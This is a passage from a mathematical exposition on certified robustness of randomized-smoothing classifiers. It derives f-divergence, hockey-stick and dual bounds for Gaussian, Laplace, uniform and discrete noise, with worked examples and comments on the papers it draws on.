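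E_P[wψ] ≥ E_P[wψ] + Σ λ_i·( E_P[f_i(w)] − τ_i ) + κ·( 1 − E_P[w] ),

because the terms with λ_i are zero or negative and the last term is zero. With f_λ = Σ λ_i·f_i, the right-hand side is

κ − Σ λ_i·τ_i − E_P[ (κ − ψ)·w − f_λ(w) ].

The expression inside the last expectation depends on w at one point at a time. At each point it is at most f_λ*(κ − ψ(z)), where

f_λ*(s) = max over v ≥ 0 of ( s·v − f_λ(v) )

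is the convex conjugate of f_λ. This gives a lower bound that no longer contains w:

E_Q[ψ] ≥ κ − Σ λ_i·τ_i − E_P[ f_λ*(κ − ψ) ].

The dual program maximises the right-hand side over κ and the λ_i. With M limits, it has M + 1 unknowns, regardless of image size. If all the limits are positive, its maximum equals the minimum of the original problem. Every choice of multipliers gives a valid lower bound, so stopping the optimiser too early can reduce the certified radius but cannot produce a false certificate.

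For votes, ψ is +1 when the label is A, −1 when it is B and 0 otherwise, and the dual becomes

maximise κ − Σ λ_i·τ_i − p_A·f_λ*(κ − 1) − p_B·f_λ*(κ + 1) − (1 − p_A − p_B)·f_λ*(κ).

For a single KL limit, f(u) = u log u and the conjugate is f_λ*(s) = λ·exp(s/λ − 1). The best κ then has a closed form, and writing s for 1/λ leaves a condition with one unknown. The score difference stays positive if, for some s > 0,

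E_P[ exp(−sψ) ] < exp(−τ).

The worst Q here has a density proportional to p·exp(−sψ), which raises the weight of a point smoothly as its score gets worse. With votes, the expectation is p_A·e^(−s) + p_B·e^s + 1 − p_A − p_B, and it is smallest at e^s = √(p_A/p_B). The condition becomes

τ < −log( 1 − (√p_A − √p_B)² ).

*CRFL* (2021), a defence for models that many clients train together without sharing their data, derives this formula from the dual. Expanding the square shows that it matches the order-1 formula that Li and colleagues derived without the dual.

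Certifying with scores can give a much larger radius than certifying with votes. Suppose there are two classes and σ = 1. On three quarters of the noisy copies, the network gives A a score of 0.9 and B a score of 0.1, and on the remaining quarter it gives them 0.3 and 0.7. A wins the vote by 0.75 to 0.25, which certifies a radius of 0.536 with KL and 0.674 with the exact bound. The score differences are 0.8 and −0.4, so the smallest value of E_P[exp(−sψ)] is 0.681 and the KL radius is 0.876.

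This is consistent with the optimality of the exact bound, which assumes that only the votes are known and that the certified classifier counts them. The network here has low confidence when it is wrong, so an attack has to do more damage to overturn its average score. The KL certificate is still about a fifth below the 1.105 given by an exact worst-case calculation with the same score distribution. *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* likewise obtained better guarantees on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by using the distribution of the scores.

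Sampling error removes a larger share of this gain than it does with votes. The certifier can choose s on a first batch of noisy copies and estimate the expectation on a fresh batch, for the same reason that the voting procedure draws fresh copies for its count. At the best s in this example, about 1.49, the quantity being averaged can range from 0.22 to 4.45. With 100,000 samples and a failure probability of 0.001, Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the error of a sample average using the range of its terms, adds 0.025 to the estimate. This lowers the certified radius from 0.876 to 0.834. A sharper inequality would recover some of this loss.

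### What a new noise or threat model requires

The certifier needs a way to draw noisy copies of the input and a function τ(r) that bounds D_f(Q‖P) over all allowed changes of size up to r. It then increases r until the program's minimum reaches zero. The certifier obtains votes or scores by sampling in the same way for any noise, so only τ(r) requires new mathematics. If the program uses several divergences, each requires its own bound.

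A divergence bound that is too high reduces the certified radius, but one that is too low makes the certificate false. The direction of the divergence also matters, because P must be the distribution that produced the votes. *CRFL* adds noise to the model's weights, and the server can only collect votes from the model it has, which an attacker may already have corrupted. P therefore corresponds to the possibly corrupted model and Q to the unknown clean model.

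*CRFL* also shows that τ need not come from a formula for two shifted noise distributions. It limits the KL divergence that the corrupted training round causes, then multiplies the limit by 2Φ(ρ/σ) − 1 for each clean round that follows, where ρ is the largest norm the weights may have and σ is the training noise. The limit shrinks because the noise in each round makes the two models harder to tell apart. In the default experiments, however, ρ is above 2 and σ is 0.01 in every round before the last, so the factor is practically 1 and those rounds leave the limit almost unchanged.

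For noise that is independent across coordinates, Rényi divergences make τ(r) much easier to find. Both densities are products over the coordinates, so E_P[(q/p)^α] is a product too, and the logarithm turns it into a sum:

D_α(Q‖P) = Σ_j D_α(Q_j‖P_j).

What remains is a calculation for one coordinate and the question of how an attacker would best divide the budget among coordinates.

Take Laplace noise of scale 1. Moving one coordinate by t gives a KL divergence of

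t + e^(−t) − 1.

This function is convex and starts at zero, so an attacker limited to an L1 perturbation of size r does best to put all of it on one coordinate, which gives τ(r) = r + e^(−r) − 1. For θ = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the certified L1 radius is 0.634. The infinite Rényi order gives a larger radius, 0.693, for the same θ.

Under an L2 budget, the attacker spreads the change evenly instead. The divergence for one coordinate is at most t²/2, so the total is at most r²/2, and a change spread over thousands of coordinates nearly reaches this bound. Gaussian noise with σ = 1 has the same limit, so the certified L2 radius is again 0.574. But Laplace noise of scale 1 has a standard deviation of 1.41. Scaled to a standard deviation of 1, its KL radius is 0.406, 29% less than the Gaussian one.

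Total variation and the other hockey-stick divergences do not add up in this way. Rose and Oprea list an upper bound for total variation, 1 − Π_j(1 − TV_j), where TV_j is the total variation in coordinate j. For a Gaussian change of length 0.637 spread evenly over the 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image, each coordinate has a total variation of 0.0046, and the bound for the whole image is above 0.99999, although the true value is 0.25. The KL divergences of the same coordinates add up to exactly the whole-image value, 0.203. Rényi limits are therefore the better starting point for a user who can analyse only one coordinate at a time, even though hockey-stick limits can prove more once someone has computed them for the whole image.

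## Hockey-stick divergences and the exact bound, noise by noise

Two hockey-stick orders recovered the whole Gaussian radius in the examples above, while total variation and KL fell short. To see why, take any event E, meaning any set of noisy inputs. Then

Q(E) − β·P(E) = ∫_E (q − βp) ≤ ∫ max(q − βp, 0) = H_β(Q‖P).

The inequality holds because the right-hand integral drops the points of E where q − βp is negative and adds every point outside E where it is positive.

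Now let E be the event that the base classifier returns some label other than A. Its clean probability is 1 − p_A, so its probability after the attack is at most

β(1 − p_A) + H_β(Q‖P).

Every β ≥ 0 gives a valid bound. The best β is the Neyman–Pearson threshold t, which the likelihood ratio q/p exceeds with clean probability 1 − p_A. At β = t, the inequality becomes an equality for the event q/p > t, where the worst base classifier does not return A. No other β can give a smaller bound, because the bound must hold for this event too, so β = t gives the exact bound for that Q. Points where q/p = t add nothing to q − tp, so ties do not change this result.

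This inequality was already present in differential privacy, where the smallest η that satisfies the privacy condition for a given κ is the hockey-stick divergence of order e^κ. PixelDP's upper bound on the runner-up's probability, e^κ·p_B + η, is the expression above. In the running example, κ = 0.82 and the smallest η, 0.273, certify the full radius of 1.282. PixelDP certified a smaller radius partly because it bounds A's loss and B's gain separately, as if an attack could achieve both in full.

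### Two orders for two votes

When the certifier has separate bounds on p_A and p_B, it can use one order for each. Applying the inequality to "not A" with order β_A and to "B" with order β_B shows that A's lead after the attack is at least

1 − β_A(1 − p_A) − H_(β_A)(Q‖P) − β_B·p_B − H_(β_B)(Q‖P).

The hockey-stick theorem of *A Framework for Robustness Certification of Smoothed Classifiers Using F-Divergences* shows that the convex program needs only the limits at the two orders that make this expression largest to give the exact bound. Adding other divergences cannot improve it. With two classes, p_B = 1 − p_A and the two orders are the same.

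The likelihood ratio must exceed β_A with clean probability 1 − p_A and exceed β_B with clean probability p_B. Since p_B is at most 1 − p_A, β_B is at least β_A. Rose and Oprea reverse this inequality when they restate the theorem. Read literally, their version would force the two orders to be equal, and the radius for the vote shares (0.5, 0.01, 0.49) would drop from 1.163 to 0.659.

An attacker can choose among many shifts, so the certifier needs the largest H_β over all of them. This maximum, as a function of β, is the privacy profile. If a single shift attains it at every order, that shift is a worst-case shift, and certifying against it alone gives the exact radius for the whole threat model. If different shifts attain the maximum at different orders, the certificate from the profile is still valid, but its radius can be smaller than the exact one.

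A worst-case shift also maximises every other f-divergence, because these are all weighted sums of hockey-stick divergences. For a smooth f,

D_f(Q‖P) = ∫ f″(β) · [ H_β(Q‖P) − max(1 − β, 0) ] dβ.

KL divergence weights the hockey-stick divergence of order β by f″(β) = 1/β, so it combines all the orders, although only one matters for a two-class vote. Total variation uses only order 1, regardless of the vote. How much radius each divergence loses depends on how far the best order is from the orders it uses, and that distance changes with the noise.

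### One coordinate and one quantile

For Gaussian, Laplace and uniform noise, an attacker with an L1 budget does best to put the whole change on one coordinate. (With Gaussian noise, the same calculation covers L2 changes in any direction.) The likelihood ratio never falls along the direction of the shift, so the worst base classifier can return B on everything beyond the point on that axis that the clean noise exceeds with probability 1 − p_A. The vote is tied once the centre of the shifted noise reaches that point, since half of the shifted noise then lies beyond it.

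The certified radius is therefore the p_A quantile of the noise in one coordinate. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan et al., 2020) proves this for L1 changes and any noise with independent coordinates whose density is symmetric and proportional to exp(−φ) for a convex φ. It also proves the radius is exact.

The best order at that radius r is the likelihood ratio at the critical point, g(0)/g(r), where g is the density of the noise in one coordinate. With p_A = 0.9, this ratio is 2.27 for Gaussian noise, 5 for Laplace noise and 1 for uniform noise.

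The divergence an attack must reach to force a tie depends only on the label probabilities, so the earlier values of 0.4 for total variation and 0.511 for KL hold for every noise. For squared Hellinger, which is 1 − ∫√(pq), Hayes's formula gives 0.106. The remaining step is to find the distance at which each noise reaches these values.

### Gaussian noise

With s = ‖δ‖/σ, the hockey-stick divergence between two Gaussians is

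H_β = Φ( s/2 − (ln β)/s ) − β·Φ( −s/2 − (ln β)/s ).

At s = 1.282 and β = 2.27, H_β is 0.273. Adding β(1 − p_A) = 0.227 bounds the vote for labels other than A at 0.5, which is a tie. At the same distance, the order-1 bound, total variation, allows those labels up to 57.8% of the vote. Since this is more than half, total variation can't certify that distance, and it certifies only up to s = 1.049.

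The order β only has to be roughly right. In this example, β = 2 certifies a radius of 1.275 and β = 3 certifies 1.248. The radius then falls faster, to 1.106 at β = 4, and β = 5 certifies nothing because β(1 − p_A) alone equals one half.

The best order is exp(r²/(2σ²)), so it rises with the confidence of the vote, from 1.03 at p_A = 0.6 to 15 at p_A = 0.99. This explains why total variation, which is the hockey-stick divergence of order 1, did well only for close votes.

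### Laplace noise

For Laplace noise of scale b and a shift of one coordinate by r, the likelihood ratio lies between e^(−r/b) and e^(r/b). For β in this range,

H_β = 1 − √β · e^(−r/(2b)),

and for larger β it is zero. Rose and Oprea prove that the one-coordinate shift is a worst-case shift for L1 changes. They first work out what happens when the attacker splits the change between two coordinates, and find that no order gains from the split. At r = 1.609b, for example, an even split lowers the total variation from 0.553 to 0.373. Their proof then extends the comparison to any number of coordinates.

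At r = b·ln 5 = 1.609b, the ratio peaks at 5, so H_5 is zero and the limit on the vote against A is 5 × 0.1 = 0.5. At any smaller r, the order e^(r/b) gives a limit of 0.1·e^(r/b), which is below 0.5. The infinite Rényi order gave the same radius because it also uses only the peak.

KL does worse with Laplace noise than with Gaussian noise. The KL divergence is r/b + e^(−r/b) − 1, which reaches 0.511 at r = 1.21b, so the certificate loses 25% of the exact radius. Total variation, the hockey-stick divergence of order 1, is 1 − e^(−r/(2b)) and reaches 0.4 at r = 1.02b, a loss of 37%. Order 1 is a poor substitute here because the best order is 5.

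PixelDP's version for Laplace noise sets η to zero and certifies a radius of (b/2)·ln(p_A/p_B), or 1.10b. At that distance, the attack could at most triple B's vote from 0.1 to 0.3, or cut A's vote from 0.9 to 0.3. The certificate extends no further because it allows for both changes at once, which is impossible in a two-class vote because the votes must sum to 1, not 0.6.

### Uniform noise

When the noise is uniform on [−γ, γ] in every coordinate, P and Q are uniform on two overlapping cubes. Let θ be the share of the clean cube that lies outside the shifted one. The two densities are equal on the overlap, so only the parts that stick out matter, and Rose and Oprea show that every f-divergence is then a fixed multiple of θ:

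D_f(Q‖P) = ( f(0) + f′(∞) ) · θ,

where f′(∞) is the slope of f(u) as u grows without limit.

For total variation the multiple is 1, so the vote against A is at most 0.1 + θ. Shifting one coordinate by r gives θ = r/(2γ), so the certificate holds up to r = 0.8γ, the exact L1 radius that Lee and colleagues found directly. Orders above 1 increase only the first term of the bound, and orders below 1 also make the total larger. With a separate bound on the runner-up, order 1 works for both votes, and the radius is γ(p_A − p_B).

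For KL, the multiple is infinite. Part of the shifted cube lies where the clean density is zero, so the likelihood ratio there is infinite, as is the average of its logarithm under Q. KL and every Rényi divergence of order 1 or above are therefore infinite for any nonzero shift, so they certify a radius of zero even when the vote is unanimous.

Rényi divergences of order below 1 stay finite. Order ½ is equivalent to squared Hellinger, which equals θ here and reaches the tie value of 0.106 at r = 0.21γ, about a quarter of the exact radius. The best order below 1, about 0.54, improves this only to 0.213γ.

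The loss is so large because uniform noise moves probability in the way that produces the most divergence. Shifting a cube removes all density from some points and adds it to others that had none, so moving 40% of the probability this way produces a divergence of 0.4. Rescaling the clean density without emptying any region produces a tie at a divergence of only 0.106, and the certificate must hold for that case too.

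When all three noises have the same standard deviation σ per coordinate, the exact L1 radii at p_A = 0.9 are 1.39σ for uniform, 1.28σ for Gaussian and 1.14σ for Laplace noise. At p_A = 0.99 the order reverses, with 1.70σ for uniform, 2.33σ for Gaussian and 2.77σ for Laplace. In practice the noise also affects p_A. On ImageNet, Yang and colleagues certified 42% of images at an L1 radius of 2 with uniform noise, against 26% with Laplace noise.

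### Replaced values and L0 changes

Words, categories and black-or-white pixels have no meaningful small changes. For such data, the usual threat model is an L0 limit, which lets the attacker change at most r coordinates, each to any value.

Lee and colleagues smooth these inputs by random replacement. Each coordinate keeps its value with probability a and otherwise takes one of K other values, each with probability c = (1 − a)/K. Any two changes to r coordinates are equivalent under this noise, and changing more coordinates increases every hockey-stick divergence, so changing exactly r coordinates is a worst-case shift.

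Computing the certificate only requires sorting the outcomes by likelihood ratio. Coordinates that the attacker doesn't change cancel in this ratio. Each changed coordinate contributes a factor of a/c if its noisy value equals the attacker's value, c/a if it equals the original value, and 1 otherwise. If m is the number of changed coordinates with the attacker's value minus the number with the original value, the ratio for the whole input is (a/c)^m. Since m ranges from −r to r, there are only 2r + 1 such ratios, however large the input is.

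Suppose each coordinate has three possible values, a = ½ and c = ¼, so that a/c = 2. If the attacker changes two coordinates, the groups are:

| Likelihood ratio | Clean probability | Shifted probability |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0625 | 0.2500 |
| 2 | 0.1250 | 0.2500 |
| 1 | 0.3125 | 0.3125 |
| ½ | 0.2500 | 0.1250 |
| ¼ | 0.2500 | 0.0625 |

With p_A = 0.9, the worst-case classifier labels noisy inputs with a total clean probability of 0.1 as B. These include the whole top group, whose probability rises from 0.0625 to 0.25 under the attack, and part of the next group, whose probability rises from 0.0375 to 0.075. B's vote is then at most 0.325. The hockey-stick formula at order 2 gives the same bound, 2 × 0.1 + 0.125 = 0.325, where 0.125 is the divergence.

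B's largest vote is 0.388 with three changed coordinates, 0.458 with four and 0.513 with five, so the certified radius is four coordinates. Total variation and the best Rényi order each certify three, and KL certifies two.

Lee and colleagues used a finer grouping. They counted how many coordinates of the noisy input differ from the clean input and how many differ from the attacked one, which gives up to (d + 1)² groups for d coordinates. Many of the probabilities involved are too small for ordinary floating-point numbers, so they computed with exact large integers. One setting of a and r took about four days for ImageNet and under a second for MNIST, though the result serves every model and image of that size. Rose and Oprea credit Bojchevski, Gasteiger and Günnemann (2020) with the coarser grouping by likelihood ratio, and turn it into a closed formula:

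H_β = Σ ( 1 − β(c/a)^m ) · Q_m, summed over every m with (a/c)^m > β,

where Q_m is the shifted probability of group m. The 2020 framework paper had given the Rényi divergences for this noise, but not this formula.

Gaussian noise can also certify L0 changes if the L2 radius is converted. When pixel values lie between 0 and 1, changing r pixels moves the image by at most √r in L2 norm. Lee and colleagues applied both certificates to the same network on black-and-white MNIST digits, which is possible because rounding Gaussian noise to black or white produces exactly the discrete noise. The average certified radius was 3.46 pixels with the discrete certificate and 1.80 with the Gaussian one. The Gaussian radius is smaller because that certificate must also hold for classifiers that see the noise before rounding, which this network does not. On ImageNet, the best discrete model certified 53.8%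 of images against a change to any one colour value, compared with 37.2% for the best Gaussian model.

MNIST images are small enough to check every attack on one or two pixels. An exhaustive search confirmed 95.4% accuracy for one-pixel attacks, close to the certified 92.1%. For two-pixel attacks, it confirmed 92.6%, but the certified accuracy was only 77.4%. This gap exists because the worst classifier with the same vote is much less robust than the trained network, not because of the divergence.

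### Inputs that mix two kinds of noise

Hockey-stick divergences do not add up over independent parts of an input, as Rényi divergences do, but an exact rule for combining them exists. If w is the likelihood ratio on the first part, then

H_β(Q₁×Q₂ ‖ P₁×P₂) = E_(Q₁)[ H_(β/w)(Q₂‖P₂) ].

The certifier averages the divergence of the second part over the outcomes of the first, adjusting the order for each outcome. This takes little computation when the first part has few distinct ratios. Rose and Oprea use this rule to combine Gaussian noise on continuous features with random replacement of discrete ones.

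For example, consider an image with one three-valued attribute, smoothed with the replacement noise above, where the attacker can change both the attribute and the pixels. The combined divergence is ½H_(β/2) + ¼H_β + ¼H_(2β), where each H is the hockey-stick divergence between the Gaussian pixel distributions. At p_A = 0.9 and σ = 1, allowing the attribute to change reduces the certified L2 radius for the pixels from 1.28 to 1.13. The KL bound, computed by adding the attribute and pixel divergences, certifies 0.82.

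The rule implies that if each of the two parts of the input has its own limit and worst-case shift, making both shifts at once is the worst case for the whole input.

### When the noise does not fit the norm

Gaussian noise has a worst-case shift for every Lp norm, since the attacker only has to make the shift's L2 length as large as the limit allows. For an L-infinity limit of r, this means moving all d coordinates by r, and the radius is 1.282σ/√d.

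With uniform noise, the attacker wants the smallest overlap between the cubes. A change δ leaves an overlap of Π(1 − |δ_i|/(2γ)), as long as no coordinate moves by more than 2γ. For norms between L1 and L-infinity, the best split has no simple formula. With η = r/(2γ), Rose and Oprea prove for L2 changes that the largest θ satisfies

√d·η ≤ −ln(1 − θ) ≤ √d·η + η²/(2(1 − η)).

This relaxation is almost exact for images, although they call it loose. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 coordinates, and p_A = 0.9, the upper bound certifies an L2 radius of 0.0184γ, and the lower bound shows that no certificate can improve on this by one part in 10,000. Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation certifies a radius forty times as large.

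Laplace noise with L2 changes is harder because no single shift is worst at every order. With r = b in the same 3,072 dimensions, changing one coordinate is worse for the defender at order 1 than spreading the change evenly, with a divergence of 0.393 against 0.383. At order 3, the even spread is worse, with a divergence of 0.110. The single-coordinate change has zero divergence there because its likelihood ratio never exceeds e ≈ 2.72.

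Rose and Oprea bound every L2 attack by a single larger shift that dominates them all at every order. This shift moves ⌈√d⌉ coordinates by the full distance r each. For CIFAR-10 that is 56 coordinates, so its L2 norm is 7.5 times the attacker's limit. At p_A = 0.9, the certified radius is about 0.18b.

Here, as with KL, the Rényi bound for L2 changes of size r is the Gaussian one with σ = b, which is αr²/(2b²) at every order α. The best order certifies a radius of 1.03b, nearly six times the radius from the dominating shift. No certificate can exceed about 1.29b, because the evenly spread attack produces a tie there. So the advantage of hockey-stick divergences depends on knowing their maximum over the attacks, and a crude bound on them can be worse than a good bound on a coarser divergence.

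The table gives the exact radius for each pair at p_A = 0.9 with two classes, and the share of that radius lost by using each of the other divergences instead. The L2 and L-infinity values are for 3,072 coordinates. The discrete noise is the three-valued example above.

| Noise and change | Worst-case shift | Finite divergences | Exact radius | Total variation loses | KL loses | Best Rényi order loses |
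|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, L1 or L2 | Any change of L2 length r | All | 1.282σ | 18% | 21% | 19% |
| Gaussian, L-infinity | All coordinates by r | All | 0.023σ | 18% | 21% | 19% |
| Laplace, L1 | One coordinate by r | All | 1.609b | 37% | 25% | 0% |
| Laplace, L-infinity | All coordinates by r | All | 0.023b | 18% | 21% | 19% |
| Laplace, L2 | None | All | Between 1.03b and 1.29b | Not known | At most 22% | At most 20% |
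| Uniform, L1 | One coordinate by r | Hockey-stick; Rényi below order 1 | 0.8γ | 0% | Everything | 73% |
| Uniform, L2 | Exists; size known within close bounds | Hockey-stick; Rényi below order 1 | 0.0184γ | Under 0.01% | Everything | 78% |
| Uniform, L-infinity | All coordinates by r | Hockey-stick; Rényi below order 1 | 0.00033γ | 0% | Everything | 78% |
| Discrete, L0 | Any r coordinates | All | 4 coordinates | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

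## Certification as a worst-case search over base classifiers

The divergence certificates start by measuring how far an attack can move the noise distribution, whereas Zhang and colleagues start from the base classifier. They search for the classifier and input perturbation that together give label A the smallest vote, considering only classifiers that match the vote on the clean input. The Neyman–Pearson argument solves this problem for one perturbation at a time, while their framework handles all perturbations in a single optimisation.

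Their main text treats two classes, so the prediction holds as long as A's vote stays above one half. Let h(z) be the probability that a base classifier returns A on the noisy input z, and let Q_δ be the shifted distribution after the change δ. If F is a class of functions that certainly contains the real base classifier, the worst case is

V = min E_(Q_δ)[h] over all allowed δ and all h in F with E_P[h] = p_A.

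The real base classifier is one of the candidates, so its vote for A after an attack is at least V. How pessimistic V is depends on F. If F contains only the given network, V is the true worst vote, but finding it means searching for the best attack through the network itself. Zhang and colleagues go to the other extreme and let F contain every function with values between 0 and 1. (Smaller classes can give larger radii, if the certifier knows more about the network than its vote.)

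### The dual bound

The constraint on the clean vote makes the problem awkward, and a Lagrange multiplier λ removes it. For any h that meets the constraint,

E_Q[h] = E_Q[h] + λ·( p_A − E_P[h] ),

because the added term is zero. Now drop the constraint and minimise the right-hand side over all of F. The minimum runs over more functions than before, so it can only be lower. For every λ this gives

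V ≥ λp_A − max over δ of D_F(λP‖Q_δ),

where D_F(λP‖Q) is the largest value of λE_P[h] − E_Q[h] over all h in F. Zhang and colleagues call D_F the discrepancy. It depends on the noise, the change and the class F, but not on the network, whose vote enters only through λp_A. They read the first term as accuracy and the second as robustness, and this reading led them to their new noise distributions.

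Every λ gives a valid bound, so the certifier can search over this one number and keep the best result. A function with a clean vote above p_A can be scaled down until its clean vote equals p_A, and scaling down never raises its vote under Q. The constraint on the clean vote can therefore be relaxed from exactly p_A to at least p_A without changing the worst case. This means the certifier only needs to search nonnegative λ and can safely use a lower confidence bound for p_A.

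### Every function between 0 and 1

For the largest class, the discrepancy has a simple form. Since

λE_P[h] − E_Q[h] = ∫ h·(λp − q),

the best choice is h = 1 wherever λp exceeds q and h = 0 elsewhere. This is the Neyman–Pearson classifier again. The discrepancy is then the integral of the positive part of λp − q. Any number u equals its positive part minus the positive part of −u, so

∫ max(λp − q, 0) = ∫ (λp − q) + ∫ max(q − λp, 0) = λ − 1 + H_λ(Q‖P).

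Substituting this into the bound gives

V ≥ max over λ of { 1 − λ(1 − p_A) − max over δ of H_λ(Q_δ‖P) }.

Zhang and colleagues do not show this calculation. A NeurIPS reviewer asked for it, arguing that any stated result deserves a proof, but in the published appendix they still write only that the result "follows a straightforward calculation".

The same reviewer objected that the theorem assumes F is compact, a condition that guarantees a minimum exists, when the class of all functions between 0 and 1 "does not seem compact to me". The reviewer also wanted infimum and supremum in place of minimum and maximum where no one had shown that an optimum exists. Zhang and colleagues agreed with both points, but the theorem still assumes compactness.

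The lower bound still holds if the minimum is replaced by an infimum. For additive noise with a density and perturbations inside an Lp ball, the minimum exists. The class of base classifiers is compact in the weak-* topology, in which functions are close when their averages under any density are close, and the problem uses only such averages. The class is not compact if functions count as close only when their values are close everywhere.

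### Laplace noise in full

For Laplace noise of scale b and an L1 budget of r, the worst perturbation puts the whole budget on one coordinate at every λ, so only that coordinate matters. If z is the position along that coordinate relative to the clean input, the likelihood ratio q/p is e^(−r/b) for z below 0, rises as e^((2z − r)/b) between 0 and r, and stays at e^(r/b) beyond r. This leaves three ranges of λ to check.

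**λ at least e^(r/b).** The ratio never exceeds λ, so λp is at least q everywhere and the discrepancy is λ − 1. The bound is 1 − λ(1 − p_A), which falls as λ grows. The best choice is the smallest λ in the range, and it gives

1 − e^(r/b)·(1 − p_A).

**λ between e^(−r/b) and e^(r/b).** The ratio equals λ at the point a = (r + b·log λ)/2, which lies between 0 and r. To the left of a, P has probability 1 − ½e^(−a/b) and Q has probability ½e^((a − r)/b). Multiplying the first by λ and subtracting the second leaves a discrepancy of λ − √λ·e^(−r/(2b)), so the bound is

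√λ·e^(−r/(2b)) − λ(1 − p_A).

Setting the derivative to zero gives √λ = e^(−r/(2b)) / (2(1 − p_A)), and the bound becomes

e^(−r/b) / ( 4(1 − p_A) ).

This λ lies below e^(r/b) when p_A is less than 1 − ½e^(−r/b). Otherwise the first formula applies.

When λ is at most e^(−r/b), λp never exceeds q, so the discrepancy is zero and the bound is at most p_A·e^(−r/b). This range gives the best bound only if p_A is below one half. Zhang and colleagues leave it out of their final formula, which is therefore too high for such p_A, but the error is harmless because there is nothing to certify when p_A is below one half.

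Both remaining formulas exceed one half under the same condition, and the radius is

r = −b·log( 2(1 − p_A) ).

They agree because the formula switches exactly at this radius. At p_A = 0.9, A keeps at least 72.8% of the vote after a change of size b (first formula), but its share could fall to 33.8% after a change of size 2b (second formula). Teng, Lee and Yuan had already derived the same radius from the Neyman–Pearson lemma.

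The second formula matters for certification once there are more than two classes. Zhang and colleagues then require A's smallest possible vote to exceed B's largest. While p_B is at most ½e^(−r/b), B's largest vote is e^(r/b)·p_B. Setting this equal to the second formula gives

r = (b/2) · log( 1 / (4p_B(1 − p_A)) ).

For vote shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the radius is 0.714b. The infinite Rényi order gave a smaller radius, 0.693b, so it is not exact for three classes, although it is for two.

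The Gaussian bound follows the same route with fewer cases. With s = ‖δ‖/σ, the region where λp exceeds q is a half-space, and the discrepancy is

λ·Φ( s/2 + (log λ)/s ) − Φ( −s/2 + (log λ)/s ).

The derivative with respect to λ is zero when the first Φ equals p_A, or log λ = s·Φ⁻¹(p_A) − s²/2. There, λp_A cancels the first term of the discrepancy, leaving Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − s), the worst-case vote that Cohen and colleagues found.

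### Two relaxations with the same result

Another reviewer asked for much more discussion of how this framework relates to *A Framework for Robustness Certification of Smoothed Classifiers Using F-Divergences*. Zhang and colleagues answered that the f-divergence method relaxes the set of shifted distributions, while theirs relaxes the classifier.

That describes the derivations well, but the results coincide for the class of all functions between 0 and 1. In the hockey-stick certificate, the vote against A is at most β(1 − p_A) plus the largest H_β over all allowed changes. Subtracting this from 1 gives the dual bound above, with β in place of λ. The multiplier is the hockey-stick order, so searching for the best λ is the same as searching for the best order.

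Each method makes both relaxations. The f-divergence program uses only the vote shares, so it covers every classifier that produces them. The dual bound considers only changes the adversary can make, but it keeps only the largest H_λ among them, so it also covers any other distribution within that limit.

The two frameworks extend in different ways. If the hockey-stick divergences are too hard to compute, the f-divergence program can use KL or another divergence, though the certified radius is smaller. The search over classifiers can instead be extended by shrinking F, the set of classifiers it searches.

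Zhang and colleagues also treat scores differently, allowing h to be a score between 0 and 1 but matching only its average. In the earlier example with scores, A's average score equals its share of the vote, so the radius is no larger than with votes alone.

### One multiplier for every change

The dual bound never exceeds V but can be smaller. Zhang and colleagues prove that the two are equal if a single shift δ* is the worst for every λ (a worst-case shift, in the terms used here). Their theorem states this condition "for any λ" and "for some" δ*, which could also mean a different δ* for each λ, but the proof uses the same δ* throughout. If δ* could vary with λ, the condition would nearly always hold and the theorem would be false.

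For a fixed Q, A's lowest possible vote under Q is a convex function of p_A. This is because mixing two functions with values between 0 and 1 gives another such function, whose votes under P and Q are the same mixture of theirs. Each λ gives a straight line with slope λ that touches the convex curve from below. Some such line touches the curve at any given p_A, so the dual bound is exact for a single Q. Zhang and colleagues use the same argument in their proof, with a separating hyperplane.

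When the adversary can choose among several changes, the true worst vote is the minimum of several convex curves. Where two of them cross, this minimum can have an upward-pointing kink, which no straight line that stays below both curves can touch.

A small example shows the loss. Suppose the adversary has two options.

- Q₁ has likelihood ratio 0 on half of P and 2 on the other half. For p_A above one half, A's lowest vote is 2p_A − 1.
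- Q₂ agrees with P on a region that holds 70% of P and moves the remaining 30% to points where P has no density. For p_A above 0.3, A's lowest vote is p_A − 0.3.

At p_A = 0.85 these votes are 0.70 and 0.55. A wins either way, and V is 0.55. The dual bound has to use the same λ for both options:

| λ | Bound for Q₁ | Bound for Q₂ | Bound for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| 1.4 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
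| 2 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The best λ is 2 for Q₁ and 1 for Q₂. The best single λ for both is 1.4, which gives a bound of 0.49, slightly too low to certify the prediction. The prediction is safe whenever p_A is above 0.80, but the dual bound certifies it only when p_A is above 0.857.

The value 0.49 corresponds to a stronger attack than the real one. In this attack, the adversary and the base classifier both see a coin that lands heads 30% of the time. On heads, the adversary uses Q₁ and the classifier returns A only on the half of P that disappears under Q₁. On tails, the adversary uses Q₂ and the classifier returns A everywhere that P has density. The clean vote is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.85, and the vote under attack is 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The real problem has no such coin, but the dual bound cannot rule it out.

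### The convex envelope and how much it costs

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (Saxena, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2026) describes the same loss in terms of privacy. For two distributions, a trade-off function gives the lowest possible rate of missed detections at each rate of false alarms, so it is the curve of worst votes with its horizontal axis reversed. The paper proves that a privacy profile determines only the convex biconjugate of the lowest trade-off function, which is the largest convex curve that never rises above it. In the example, this replaces the kink with a straight line from a vote of 0 at p_A = 0.5 to a vote of 0.7 at p_A = 1.

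Saxena and colleagues also prove that there is no loss if a single pair of inputs attains the whole privacy profile, which is again the strong-duality condition. Their certificate maximises e^(−ε)·(p_A − δ(ε)), where δ(ε) is the privacy profile with P and Q exchanged. Setting λ = e^(−ε) gives the dual bound of Zhang and colleagues. Saxena and colleagues credit both earlier frameworks with using this idea implicitly.

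The remedy is to split the threat model into parts, find the best λ for each part, and then take the smallest bound. In the example, this gives 0.70 for Q₁ and 0.55 for Q₂, so the prediction is certified at its true worst vote, 0.55.

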